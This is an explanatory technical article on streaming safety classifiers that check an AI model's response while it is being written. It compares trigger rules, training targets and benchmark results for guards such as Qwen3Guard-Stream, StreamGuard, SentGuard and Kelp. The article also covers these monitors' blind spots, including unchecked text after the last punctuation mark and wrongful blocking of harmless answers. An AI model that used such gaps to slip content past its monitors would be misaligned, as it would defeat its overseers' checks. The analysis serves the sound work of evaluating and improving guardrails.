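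## How does a classifier judge a response that is still being written?

A streaming classifier repeatedly scores a response as it grows, and a trigger rule turns those scores into one decision to stop the assistant or let it continue. Each extra check can catch harm but can also raise a false alarm. Some streaming systems learn to detect text that is already unsafe, while others learn to estimate how likely the response is to become unsafe, so even perfect versions of the two could get different F1 scores on the same benchmark.

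### Scores, checks and trigger rules

Write x for the prompt and y_1, y_2, …, y_T for the tokens of the response. A streaming guard then has three parts:

- The score s_t rates the prefix y_1 … y_t. It depends only on the prompt and those t tokens.
- The schedule lists the positions at which the guard runs. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, treat the usual designs as different schedules: (1, 2, …, T) for a guard that checks every token, (T) for a full-response guard, and the sentence ends for their own system. The system must choose each position without looking ahead.
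- The trigger rule takes the scores so far and decides whether to stop.

Most trigger rules first compare each score with a threshold and count an alarm when the score reaches it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the eight tokens of a short response score 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4. Tokens 2, 4, 5 and 7 raise alarms, and the outcome depends on the rule:

| Trigger rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
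| Any alarm | Stops at token 2 |
| Two alarms in a row | Stops at token 5 |
| Four alarms in total | Stops at token 7 |
| Final score only | Lets the response through |

### Reusing a full-response guard

The simplest streaming guard is a full-response guard that treats every prefix as if it were a finished answer. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) names two existing guardrail toolkits that work this way. Under the any-alarm rule, which flags a response if any prefix triggers an alarm, these extra checks can only increase false alarms and reduce misses compared with checking the finished response alone.

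Let d_k be 1 if the guard flags the prefix at check k and 0 if it doesn't, and let the last check, K, cover the complete response. The full-response verdict is d_K, and the streaming verdict is

D = max(d_1, d_2, …, d_K)

The maximum includes d_K, so D is at least d_K for every response. The streaming guard therefore flags everything the full-response guard flags, and possibly more, so its recall and false-positive rate are both at least as high.

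Checking prefixes can raise or lower F1. A guard that catches 90 of 100 harmful items and wrongly flags 5 of 100 safe ones has an F1 of 0.923. If checking prefixes makes it catch 3 more harmful items but wrongly flag 15 more safe ones, its F1 falls to 0.873.

The proof holds only if both settings use the same weights, instructions and threshold, the guard always gives the same verdict on the same text, and the guard checks the complete response at the end. The last condition can fail in practice because the code that Yu and colleagues use to split responses ignores any text after the last punctuation mark. The guard may therefore never check all of an answer that breaks off mid-sentence.

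The trigger rule, which sets how many alarms it takes to stop a response, also affects recall. Li, Sheng and colleagues ran four full-response classifiers on prefixes, and the false-positive rate rose for all four. But recall on harmful responses fell from 94.5% to 90.6% for one of them, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the team stopped a response only after k alarms in total and chose k between 1 and 10 on validation data. Recall could not have fallen with k = 1, so the chosen k was presumably larger.

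### How false alarms add up

Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of the tokens in safe responses, and a typical response has 300 tokens. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a response is

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26

If a classifier wrongly flags one token in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it interrupts about one in four safe 300-token responses. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts this to about 0.03%, because each of the 299 neighbouring pairs has a one-in-a-million chance (0.001 × 0.001) of raising two false alarms. Requiring two alarms anywhere in the response is much weaker and still stops about 3.7% of safe responses.

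However, neighbouring tokens' errors aren't independent. Two neighbouring prefixes are identical except for one token, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. A safe answer about preventing an overdose may look dangerous for a whole sentence. The next table keeps the rate at 0.1% of tokens and changes only how the false alarms cluster:

| Pattern of false alarms | Safe responses stopped by any alarm | Safe responses stopped by two in a row |
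|---|---|---|
| Independent at every token | 26% | 0.03% |
| In separate runs of five tokens | 6% | 6% |
| On every token of one response in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Assuming that false alarms are independent overstates how often a rule that stops at any alarm will stop safe responses, and greatly understates how often a rule that requires two alarms in a row will. When false alarms come in runs, requiring two in a row removes hardly any of them. A per-token error rate doesn't show whether false alarms come in runs, so a team has to run the whole system on safe responses and count how many it stops.

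### Qwen3Guard-Stream: locating the first unsafe token

Qwen3Guard-Stream adds two classification heads to the final layer of a Qwen3 language model, one for the user's prompt and one for the assistant's response. Each head has its own weights and turns the hidden state h into two sets of probabilities:

x = LayerNorm(W_pre · h)

severity = softmax(W_risk · x)

category = softmax(W_cat · x)

LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range, and softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The severity labels are safe, controversial and unsafe, and the category labels are the types of harm in Qwen's policy. The prompt head gives one verdict, at the marker that ends the user's message, and the response head gives a verdict after every token. The surrounding software determines what happens after each verdict, and can end the conversation before any answer appears.

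To train the response head, the Qwen team had to find the token at which each harmful response turned unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two tests that the team applied to the prefixes of every response labelled unsafe or controversial:

1. Several language models continue the prefix to the end. Each continuation is a rollout. Qwen3Guard-Gen then labels the completed responses, and the prefix fails the test if at least 85% of them come out as unsafe or controversial. The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotations in a pilot.
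2. A much larger general model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads the prefix alone. Its instructions are to judge the text as it stands, without guessing what comes next. The prefix fails if this model calls it unsafe.

The boundary token is the first token at which the prefix fails both tests. The labels switch there from safe to the label of the whole response.

The second test corrects the first test's tendency to place the boundary too early. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house while the neighbour is away, and the assistant writes "Sure, here is how to get in: break the small pane beside the back door". Language models may continue the first seven words into burglary advice nearly every time, so rollouts alone would place the boundary before the assistant has given any advice. A judge that reads only those seven words should find nothing harmful, which moves the boundary to the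 part about the pane.

This method passes the labelling models' standards on to the streaming guard. If Qwen3Guard-Gen misses a type of harm, the share of rollouts judged unsafe will rarely reach 85%, and the streaming guard will get no training signal for that harm. The labels also never return to safe after the boundary, even if the assistant later withdraws its advice.

During training, the response loss is an average over all tokens. It always includes the error in severity, and adds the error in category only where the true label is unsafe or controversial. In its tests, Qwen flags a response when two tokens in a row are flagged, and gives the response the second token's category. Qwen calls this debouncing. The rule is separate from the model's weights, so a team that stops at the first flagged token is running a more sensitive guard than the one Qwen tested.

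### StreamGuard: forecasting the rest of the response

StreamGuard, the system in *Predict, Don't React*, also learns from rollouts, but its target is the average harm of the responses that a prefix could lead to:

V(x, y_1 … y_t) = E[harm of the finished response | it begins with y_1 … y_t]

E stands for the expected value, and a judge model rates harm from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated V with 16 rollouts per prefix, four each from two sizes of Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They scored each rollout with Qwen3Guard's 8B model under strict mapping and used the average as the target. If the judge gives 12 of the 16 a score of 1 and the rest 0, the target is 0.75. At the last token, the target is the response's own label.

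A single linear layer on top of a language model learns to predict these values. Rollouts take a lot of compute, so for long responses the team computed targets densely near the beginning and only at intervals later. The targets are tied to pieces of text rather than to tokens in one model's vocabulary, so the team could reuse them to train Gemma and Qwen models that divide text into tokens differently.

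The forecast has no single correct value, because it depends on which models write the continuations. An opening looks safer when the model continuing it refuses often than when the model complies. A guard built with continuations from Llama 3 8B alone flagged 94% of harmful responses in time, compared with 86% for one built with continuations from Qwen2.5 7B alone. The forecast also depends on how the 16 scores are combined. Taking the highest score instead of the average changes the target to whether any sampled continuation is harmful, and it raised the share of safe XSTest responses that the guard flagged from 4.5% to 6.8%.

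### SentGuard: waiting for the end of a sentence

Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable verdict. Their SentGuard, a generative guard model with 4 billion parameters, runs at the end of each sentence. It reads the conversation so far and writes "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", followed by a risk level and any harm categories.

A buffer holds text back until the guard has cleared it. While the assistant writes the fourth sentence, the guard checks the text up to the end of the third, and the user can read the first two. These "sentences" are often only parts of sentences, because the code also splits at commas. In the team's latency test, an average response had 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces.

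Fewer checks mean fewer chances for a false alarm. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, 16 checks would stop 1.6% of safe responses and 160 checks would stop 15%. This calculation holds the error rate per check fixed, but the real difference depends on how that rate changes.

The training set, StreamSafe, has about 61,500 complete and partial conversations. Annotations mark the first sentence with evidence of harm in each harmful response. The team labelled up to two prefixes ending before that point as safe, and up to three ending just after it, plus the whole response, as unsafe. They also included one early prefix and the complete text of each safe response. Much of the training therefore focuses on the few sentences around the point where a response turns harmful, which is where a streaming guard most needs to be accurate.

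The "uncertain" label covers prefixes with signs of risk but too little evidence for a firm verdict. Yu and colleagues count this label as unsafe in the main streaming tests, so an alarm from SentGuard can mean that the text is already harmful or only that it might become so.

### FreoStream: a second opinion on each alarm

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, June 2026) checks a streaming guard's alarms against a forecast of the rest of the response. When the guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, flags a token, a second judge runs while the assistant keeps writing. This judge, which is the same model with a small added module, summarizes how the response will probably continue, reasons about the whole response and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system blocks the response only if both the guard and the second judge find it unsafe.

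To train the second judge, the team cut responses off at random points and had GPT-4o write both a summary of the likely continuation and an analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each summary with the real continuation. The team discarded poor matches and analyses that contradicted the known label.

Requiring two judges to agree has the opposite effect to the any-alarm rule. If the first guard is unchanged, the second judge can only remove flags, so neither recall nor the false-positive rate can rise. In the team's tests, adding the second judge cut wrongful blocking of sensitive but harmless material from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the share of successful jailbreaks rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%.

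The team also trained the first guard further, using both token labels and the reasoning examples. Each set of examples yields a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. To keep unrelated skills out of the guard, the team used only the part of the reasoning gradient that lies along the safety gradient g. That part equals c × g for some number c, so the combined update is

g + c × g = (1 + c) × g

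The reasoning examples can therefore change the length of a step but not its direction, unless c falls below −1, which reverses the step. The first guard's improvement may be due more to the token labels, which came from the larger Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B.

### Reading the assistant's hidden states

An assistant computes a hidden state for every token it handles, and a small module can score those states directly, so the operator doesn't need a second language model to read the text. But the module works only with the model it was built for, and it needs access to that model's internals, which companies that use an assistant through an API usually don't have.

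*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) attaches a classification head to the assistant's final layer, beside the part that predicts the next word. The head is trained on labels for both tokens and sentences, and a technique called label disambiguation refines the token labels.

Kelp, from Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, adds a memory. The assistant's weights stay frozen, and a module with 20 million parameters updates a running record of risk at each token:

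new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × new evidence

The module computes z, a set of values between 0 and 1, from the current token and the old memory. Strong evidence can raise z and overwrite the memory quickly, while weak evidence leaves most of the memory in place. A small extrapolation step then extends the latest change so that rising risk shows a little earlier.

Kelp is trained only on labels for whole responses. By default, training treats the first ten tokens of every response as safe and gives the last ten the label of the whole response. The tokens in between have no labels, so training constrains their scores with two penalties, one for frequent changes in the score and one for decreases in risk. This approach suits a response that starts innocently and turns harmful, but it mislabels the opening of one that is harmful from its first words.

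In *ADTGuard*, the module selects which of the frozen model's layers to read at each token, and its training targets change as it learns. At first, every token of a harmful response has a target of 1, meaning harmful. After each pass through the data, the method computes an onset profile, which is the share of the total rise in the module's own risk estimate that has occurred by each token. If the estimates for four tokens were 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the profile would be 0, 0.25, 1 and 1. The new targets are a weighted average of this profile and the original label, and the profile's weight grows over time. With equal weights, the targets would be 0.5, 0.625, 1 and 1. No one has to annotate where harm begins, but if the module's estimate rises in the wrong place, training may reinforce the mistake.

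Li, Sheng and colleagues describe the Streaming Content Monitor as a separate Qwen2.5 model with 0.5, 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned in full and run beside the assistant. It needs the assistant's text but not its internals, although Yu and colleagues also list it among the systems that reuse the assistant's hidden states.

To label tokens for the monitor, the team first had a language model mark the harmful sentences in about 29,000 responses. Within those sentences, the team labelled content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and function words such as "the" as harmless. A high score therefore means that the current word contributes to harm, and the next word can be labelled safe again. The monitor stops the response after k alarms in total. Requiring two alarms in a row would work poorly because function words interrupt runs of harmful words.

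During training, a second scorer judges the whole response from its last token. An extra loss rewards agreement between the two levels:

agreement = 1 − w + w × m

Here w is the score for the whole response and m is the highest token score. If w is 0.9 and m is 0.2, agreement is 0.28. Training pushes the two scores to agree. The team removes the second scorer before deployment.

### "Already unsafe" and "likely to become unsafe"

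The burglary example shows how far the two main targets can differ. The rollout counts below are invented:

| Text so far | Harmful rollouts out of 16 | Already unsafe? | Forecast of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure," | 12 | No | 0.75 |
| "Sure, here is how to get in:" | 15 | No | 0.94 |
| The same, then "break the small pane beside the back door" | 16 | Yes | 1.00 |
| The same, then "call them and ask where the spare key is" | 1 | No | 0.06 |

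A perfect detector of unsafe text would stop the answer about the pane and let the answer about the key through. A perfect forecaster with a threshold of 0.9 would stop both at the colon, because they are the same text up to that point. A benchmark that labels finished responses would give the forecaster one correct detection and one false alarm. Yet the forecast would be accurate, since one in 16 such openings ends harmlessly. The forecaster would also stop the harmful answer before the user could read any of the advice.

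By the same reasoning, a perfect forecaster that stops responses at threshold η is only guaranteed a precision of η, because the chance that a stopped response would have ended up harmful is at least η but may be no higher. With a threshold of 0.5, it would catch every harmful response, but up to half of the responses it stopped could be safe, giving an F1 as low as 0.67. A perfect detector of unsafe text would score 1.00 on the same benchmark.

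Other tests favour guards that forecast harm. The timing test in *Predict, Don't React* uses 813 responses, all of them harmful, and counts an alarm as on time if it comes at any point before the end of the sentence where people located the harm, so an early alarm can't count against a guard. A guard that flagged every token would stop each response at its second token and score 100%. The paper therefore also measures false alarms on the safe XSTest responses, all of which such a guard would flag.

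## How much accuracy is lost in streaming, and is the loss larger in small models?

A guard trained for streaming usually scores at most about three F1 points below a comparable guard that reads the finished response. In English, the loss is about the same at 0.6 billion parameters as at 8 billion. In other languages, the smallest Qwen3Guard model loses more than the largest, and on one multilingual test it loses about ten points. Guards trained only on finished responses can do much worse when they check every prefix, mainly because they stop many more safe responses.

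### Checking the two-point claim

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* puts the average loss from streaming at "merely around two points". In the Qwen team's tests on six groups of benchmarks, the average gap between the streaming and non-streaming models is consistent with that claim at 8 billion parameters (1.9 points) and 4 billion (1.5), but it is larger at 0.6 billion (about 3.7).

That average mixes two comparisons. Both models read the whole prompt before judging it, so the prompt scores compare a classification head with a written label. The response scores also reflect the streaming model's partial view of the text, its token-level training labels and its two-token trigger rule. The published averages also use the better mapping for each benchmark, which favours whichever model gains more from switching mappings. The next table gives the generative model's lead both ways, with negative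 numbers where the streaming model scored higher.

| Benchmarks | 8B, published | 8B, strict throughout | 0.6B, published | 0.6B, strict throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 1.7 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Chinese prompts | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Multilingual prompts (RTP-LX) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| English responses | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Chinese responses | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
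| Multilingual responses (PolyGuard) | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

On English prompts, the 8B generative and streaming models score within a point of each other when the same mapping is used throughout. Under strict mapping, the generative model averages 86.2 and the streaming model 86.7. Under loose mapping, the generative model leads by 0.8 points. Its published lead comes from switching mappings, which adds 3.8 points to its score and only 1.6 to the streaming model's. The streaming model's strict verdicts are already more moderate. It scores 75.3 on ToxicChat and 74.0 on OpenAI Moderation, compared with about 69 on each for the generative model, but it scores 5.7 points lower on Aegis. In English and Chinese, then, replacing the written label with a classification head loses almost no accuracy.

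The gap on English responses remains after the change of mapping, at 2.7 points for 8 billion parameters, 2.0 for 4 billion and 2.4 for 0.6 billion. Since the English prompt scores show no loss, the response loss probably comes from the partial text, the token labels or the trigger rule. The Qwen team did not publish a test that changes only one of these.

The team adds that the streaming models still outperform earlier guards. On English responses, this is true of the 4B and 8B models, which average 81.8 and 81.1, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard-7B. The 0.6B model averages 79.2, slightly below WildGuard, which is about twelve times as large and reads the finished response.

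### Extra false alarms on safe answers

The loss on English responses varies a lot between benchmarks. For the 8B model under strict mapping, it is 0.4 points on Think and 0.7 on BeaverTails, but 4.6 on XSTest and 5.9 on SafeRLHF. XSTest is the only benchmark where all three model sizes lose more than four points. It contains many safe answers to dangerous-sounding questions, so a guard that reacts to alarming words early in an answer scores worse on it.

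*Predict, Don't React* reran the 8B streaming model on XSTest and reported its false-positive rate along with its F1. Together, these figures give the underlying counts. Under strict mapping, the model caught 77 of the 78 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 20 of the 368 safe ones. Under loose mapping, it caught 76 and wrongly flagged 17. (The paper prints the two results the other way round. This is almost certainly a slip, because strict mapping flags every response that loose mapping flags.)

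With an F1 of 92.1 on the same set, the generative model raised at most 13 false alarms, even if it caught every harmful response. The streaming model misses only one harmful response, so its loss on XSTest comes from extra false alarms. It is unclear from the published scores whether the same is true on SafeRLHF, where the 4B model's loss is smaller, at 2.2 points.

### Size and design together

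If the losses from the smaller size and from the streaming design simply added up, the small streaming model's score would be

expected score = small generative + large streaming − large generative

For English responses, this gives 81.6 + 80.9 − 83.6 = 78.9, and the actual score is 79.2. The table does the same for the other groups, with strict mapping throughout:

| Benchmarks | Generative 8B | Generative 0.6B | Streaming 8B | Streaming 0.6B | Expected for streaming 0.6B |
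|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English responses | 83.6 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| Chinese responses | 85.9 | 84.8 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| PolyGuard responses | 77.2 | 73.9 | 74.9 | 70.6 | 71.6 |
| RTP-LX prompts | 85.0 | 74.8 | 82.7 | 64.4 | 72.5 |

In English, the loss from using a smaller model and the loss from streaming add together, so a team can estimate the small streaming model's score from the other three scores. In the other rows, the small streaming model does worse than this estimate.

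For Chinese responses, one benchmark causes the entire shortfall. It is the Qwen team's own collection of 4,038 responses on politically sensitive topics, half of them harmful. Without it, the expected and actual averages are both 81.4. The political set also shows how much the choice of mapping can matter for a streaming guard:

| Political responses, F1 | Generative, strict | Streaming, strict | Generative, loose | Streaming, loose |
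|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 89.4 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 63.4 |
| 4B | 90.3 | 89.7 | 84.1 | 68.5 |
| 8B | 90.4 | 90.9 | 85.3 | 70.5 |

Only the smallest model loses much from streaming under strict mapping, but all three lose heavily under loose mapping, the smallest by almost 20 points. If neither 0.6B model raised any false alarms, their loose scores would mean that the generative one catches 71% of the harmful responses and the streaming one 46%. The streaming models seem to recognise most of this material but label it "controversial" where the generative models label it "unsafe". The problem is specific to responses, since on the political prompts the 0.6B streaming model scores higher than the generative one under loose mapping, 76.1 to 73.0. The published averages use the strict score for this set, so they don't show the heavier losses that a team would face if it chose loose mapping to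 reduce false alarms.

PolyGuard's responses cover 17 languages. On average, the 8B model loses 2.3 points with streaming and the 0.6B model loses 3.3. In English, the streaming version of the 0.6B model scores 0.4 points higher than the non-streaming version. It scores 5.8 points lower in Japanese, 5.7 lower in Korean and an average of 4.0 lower in the eight languages grouped as "others".

The RTP-LX result is the most extreme, and part of it may be an error. The Qwen team reports an average of 64.4 for the small streaming model, but its scores by language (ten listed separately, plus an average of 61.5 for another 30) imply about 65.8. The same calculation matches the reported averages exactly for the generative models and gives slightly higher averages than reported for the larger streaming models (80.8 instead of 80.2 at 4B, and 82.8 instead of 82.7 at 8B). Even at 65.8, the small streaming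 model is almost seven points below what the separate losses predict.

Nearly all of that shortfall comes from the 30 grouped languages, where the small model's score drops from 72.2 in the generative version to 61.5 in the streaming version. The 8B model's score drops only from 83.9 to 81.9. In English, the small streaming model is again slightly ahead, with 91.1 against 90.2.

RTP-LX contains only prompts, so partial text and the trigger rule can't explain the loss. The cause must be the head or the way the team trained it. Perhaps a new head needs more examples in each language than a model that writes its verdict in words it has already learned, but the team reports no experiment on this. Even the 8B streaming model trails its generative counterpart by 10.6 points on RTP-LX's Chinese prompts and by 7.4 on its Japanese ones. A company can avoid this loss by checking prompts with the small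 generative model and using the streaming model only for responses.

### One guard under two rules

Qwen's comparison changes the model as well as the procedure. Li, Wu and colleagues, who developed Kelp, kept the weights the same and scored each guard twice, first using only its verdict on the finished response and then using the any-alarm rule. For the text tests, they had Qwen3-8B answer the prompts, because a streaming guard has to judge responses from the model it protects, not old responses from other models. Their WildGuard test has 1,725 of these responses. Kimi-K2, a language model that had agreed with human labels on 97% of a trial set, labelled 284 of them harmful.

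On this test, ShieldHead falls from 0.585 to 0.331 F1 when any token can stop the response, while Llama Guard 3 rises from 0.481 to 0.560. The same mechanism can produce both changes, because extra checks can only add flags, and these may land on harmful responses or on safe ones. The paper prints only F1, but the following invented counts would give the observed scores:

| Guard and rule | Harmful caught, of 284 | Safe flagged, of 1,441 | F1 |
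|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, finished response | 100 | 32 | 0.481 |
| Llama Guard 3, any check | 170 | 154 | 0.559 |
| ShieldHead, finished response | 200 | 200 | 0.585 |
| ShieldHead, any token | 280 | 1,128 | 0.331 |

A guard that misses most of the harm at first has a lot to gain from more chances to catch it. One that already catches most of it can gain little, and its extra flags fall mainly on safe responses. The number of checks differs as well. ShieldHead gives a verdict at every token, but the team ran Llama Guard 3 only once for every ten. (The paper doesn't make clear whether Llama Guard saw all the text so far or only the latest ten tokens. If it saw only the latest ten, the streaming rule could also have missed some responses that the full check caught.)

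A higher streaming F1 doesn't necessarily mean a better guard. On a set of 200 responses to prompts with images, Llama Guard's F1 rises from 0.236 to 0.708 with streaming. But 110 of the responses are harmful, so a guard that flagged all 200 would score 0.710.

Kelp loses far less accuracy than ShieldHead. Its F1 drops by 1.3 points on the WildGuard test and by 0.4 to 2.5 points on the other three sets, even though a single flagged token is enough to stop a response. For a version of Kelp trained on FineHarm, the dataset used for the Streaming Content Monitor, moving from judging the finished response to the any-alarm rule raised recall from 98.4% to 99.1% and the false-positive rate from 2.0% to 3.6%.

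Two versions of a classifier can score almost the same on finished responses and differ widely in streaming. Li, Wu and colleagues trained a version of Kelp with the same memory module but without the penalties for fluctuations in its risk score. On finished WildGuard responses, the two versions score 0.843 and 0.846. Under the any-alarm rule, the version without the penalties falls to 0.509, while the full version falls only to 0.833. The drop does not appear on S-Eval, another of the four sets, where the version without the penalties scores 0.897 on finished responses and 0.901 in streaming.

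Qwen3Guard's generative model has a similar weakness on some kinds of text. Yu and colleagues ran it on partial responses and measured how many safe responses it flagged at any point:

| Safe responses flagged at some prefix | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| SafeRLHF | 20.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 7.9% | 4.0% |
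| StreamSafe | 45.4% | 12.6% |

On finished StreamSafe responses, the generative model has an F1 of 95.3. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and safe responses, that score would require a false-positive rate of at most 10%. At a false-positive rate of 45.4%, F1 on such a set could not exceed 82, even if the guard caught every harmful response.

StreamSafe's responses include the assistant's reasoning, which may explain the jump. A model reasoning about whether to refuse a request often begins by describing the harm, and a guard that treats this opening as a complete answer may well flag it. The difference between the two designs is much smaller on the other four sets. Part of that difference arises because the generative model is stricter, since it also catches more of the harmful responses within their first six sentences on all five sets.

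The streaming model's 3.8% on XSTest is 14 responses, while *Predict, Don't React* reports 17 to 20. The count depends on how the evaluator runs the test, even with the same model and benchmark.

### Training for prefixes at different sizes

Li, Sheng and colleagues trained full-response classifiers from three sizes of Qwen2.5, ran them on prefixes and compared them with their own Streaming Content Monitor at the same sizes. The scores are the mean of F1 on harmful and F1 on safe responses:

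| Size | Full-response classifier, finished text | Same classifier, prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The reused classifiers lose 7.0, 10.4 and 14.2 points, with larger models losing more. The largest model's false-positive rate rises from 6.7% to 36.8%, and the smallest model's rises from 3.2% to 12.4%. This is weak evidence that larger models are worse at judging prefixes, because the 7B classifier was already the worst of the three on finished text, which suggests that its training went badly. The monitor, which learned from token labels, nearly matches the full-response classifier at the two smaller sizes and beats it at 7 billion parameters.

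The monitor's scores also depend on how many alarms it takes to stop a response. Raising that number from one to ten increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. The scores in the table use the number of alarms that did best on validation data for each model.

*Predict, Don't React* offers a wider range of model sizes. Its StreamGuard models use Qwen's two-token rule and a fixed threshold of 0.5:

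| StreamGuard base model | Average F1 on six response sets | Safe XSTest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 0.3B | 75.3 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 79.4 | 7.2% |
| Llama 3, 1B | 80.2 | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 81.3 | 5.2% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 80.1 | 8.2% |
| Llama 3, 3B | 81.0 | 6.0% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 81.9 | 4.5% |

The Llama models gain only 1.7 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and about half of that comes from XSTest. The drop is steeper below 1 billion, where the 0.3B Gemma model scores six points lower than the 1B version and flags more than twice as many safe XSTest responses. The choice of base model also matters, since the 1B Gemma model beats the 3B Llama model even though the team built the training targets mainly for Llama models.

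The method of constructing the targets affected response F1 more than increasing model size from 1B to 8B. Using the highest harm score among the sampled continuations instead of the average lowered the 8B model's response F1 from 81.9 to 79.0, below the 1B model's score with the standard targets.

The StreamGuard models have no full-response versions, so the results don't measure the loss from streaming directly. As an outside reference, the full-response model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B averages 83.6 on the same six sets, 1.7 points above the largest StreamGuard model. At 0.6B, StreamGuard scores 79.4 and Qwen3Guard-Stream scores 78.8 under strict mapping, so two quite different training targets lead to nearly the same result.

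Yu and colleagues found no effect of model size. They trained SentGuard on four Qwen models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, and all four scored between 98.6 and 98.9 on finished StreamSafe responses. The test data was built in the same way as the training data, and scores this close to 100 leave a larger model almost no room to do better. The team doesn't give false-alarm rates for each size.

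Size makes a much bigger difference on sensitive but harmless material. Wang and colleagues measured wrongful refusals on four collections of such requests, with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 writing the answers:

| Wrongful refusals | GPT-4o answers | DeepSeek-R1 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, finished response | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | 28.4% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 11.4% | 11.3% |

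The small streaming model blocks more than either of the other models with both assistants. With GPT-4o, the gap between the two streaming sizes is 17 points and the gap between the two designs is 11. The general benchmarks contain many clearer cases, which may be why the small model seems to lose so little on them. These figures count only false alarms, so part of the difference could come from a stricter cut-off. GPT-5 judged whether each outcome was a wrongful refusal, and some refusals may have come from the assistant rather than the safety model. The comparison omits the 8B generative model, and another table in the same paper gives 16.7% for the 8B streaming model without explaining the difference.

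### Home tests and weak baselines

Most of these developers tested their guards on data that resembles their training data. SentGuard has the highest average full-response F1 in Yu and colleagues' comparison, 88.7 against 88.5 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. The lead comes from StreamSafe, the team's own dataset, on which SentGuard scores 98.7 and Qwen3Guard 95.3. Qwen3Guard averages higher on the other four datasets, 86.8 against 86.2.

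StreamGuard's lead is less one-sided. Its developers trained it on the official training sets of several benchmarks, including BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard. Under strict mapping, the 8B model beats Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B by an average of 1.1 points on the matching test sets and 1.8 points on the three response sets without matching training data. But most of the 1.8-point lead comes from SafeRLHF, which shares its prompts with BeaverTails. On the other two sets, StreamGuard is 2.4 points ahead on XSTest and 1.7 behind on HarmBench.

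Some of Kelp's baselines were poor choices for a streaming test. Li, Wu and colleagues report that Kelp's average streaming F1 is 15.61 points higher than the best earlier method's. That figure matches Kelp's lead over a variant of DSA, a method not originally designed for streaming. On two of the four test sets, this variant scores 0.7097 and 0.7461, exactly what a guard would get by flagging every response. A small RoBERTa classifier trained on the same data as Kelp is only about four points behind it.

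The researchers also fine-tuned two ordinary guards on the benchmark's training data. Llama Guard 3's streaming F1 on the WildGuard test rose from 0.560 to 0.888, above Kelp's 0.833. Across all four sets, Kelp's lead over the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma shrank from about 18 points to 2. Much of the original gap therefore came from unfamiliar data. Kelp's 20-million-parameter module still did well to match guards of that size, but the results don't show that ordinary guards inevitably fail in streaming.

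Qwen also tested its own models, but its streaming and non-streaming models share a policy and were scored on the same public benchmarks. Any advantage from testing its own models should raise both scores and mostly cancel in the difference between them. Qwen's results are therefore the best available estimate of the loss from streaming, even though the team published only one score per model. When StreamGuard's developers repeated the training, the standard deviation of response scores on a single benchmark was at most 0.7 points for their three main Llama models, and 2.4 points on XSTest for the smallest Gemma model. If Qwen's models vary as much, the 0.7-point lead of its 4B streaming model over the 8B one could be chance, but the small model's loss on RTP-LX is probably too large to be.

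## How early does a streaming classifier act, and what does it cost?

On the main public timing test, Qwen3Guard-Stream flags about nine in ten harmful responses by the end of the sentence in which the harm begins. The test is easier than it looks because the harm nearly always begins in the first sentence and the set contains no safe responses to flag by mistake. How much streaming slows the assistant depends mostly on where the classifier runs. A separate guard that shares a processor with an assistant of the same size can nearly double the time per token, while a small module that uses the assistant's hidden states adds a few percent.

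### What F1 leaves out

Under F1, a streaming classifier gets full credit for catching a harmful response, however late it flags it. Suppose a 400-token response turns harmful at token 50. A classifier that stops it at token 60 and one that stops it at token 395 both get one true positive, but the second lets the user read almost the whole response.

*Predict, Don't React* reports the same F1, 95.9, for two 8B guards on the same harmful responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream raises its first alarm after the harmful sentence has ended in 2.2% of these responses, compared with 6.3% for a StreamGuard model trained on continuations from only Qwen2.5 7B.

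Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, found a wider gap while developing ToRA, an add-on that runs a second, safety-checking path through an assistant's upper layers. ToRA caught 83.6% of harmful responses with a median delay of 5 tokens when trained with labels for where harm begins. A pilot version trained without those labels caught 85.0%, with a median delay of 25 tokens.

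Researchers use several measures of timing:

- An alarm is late if it comes after the end of the sentence where annotators located the harm, and otherwise on time. A response with no alarm is missed.
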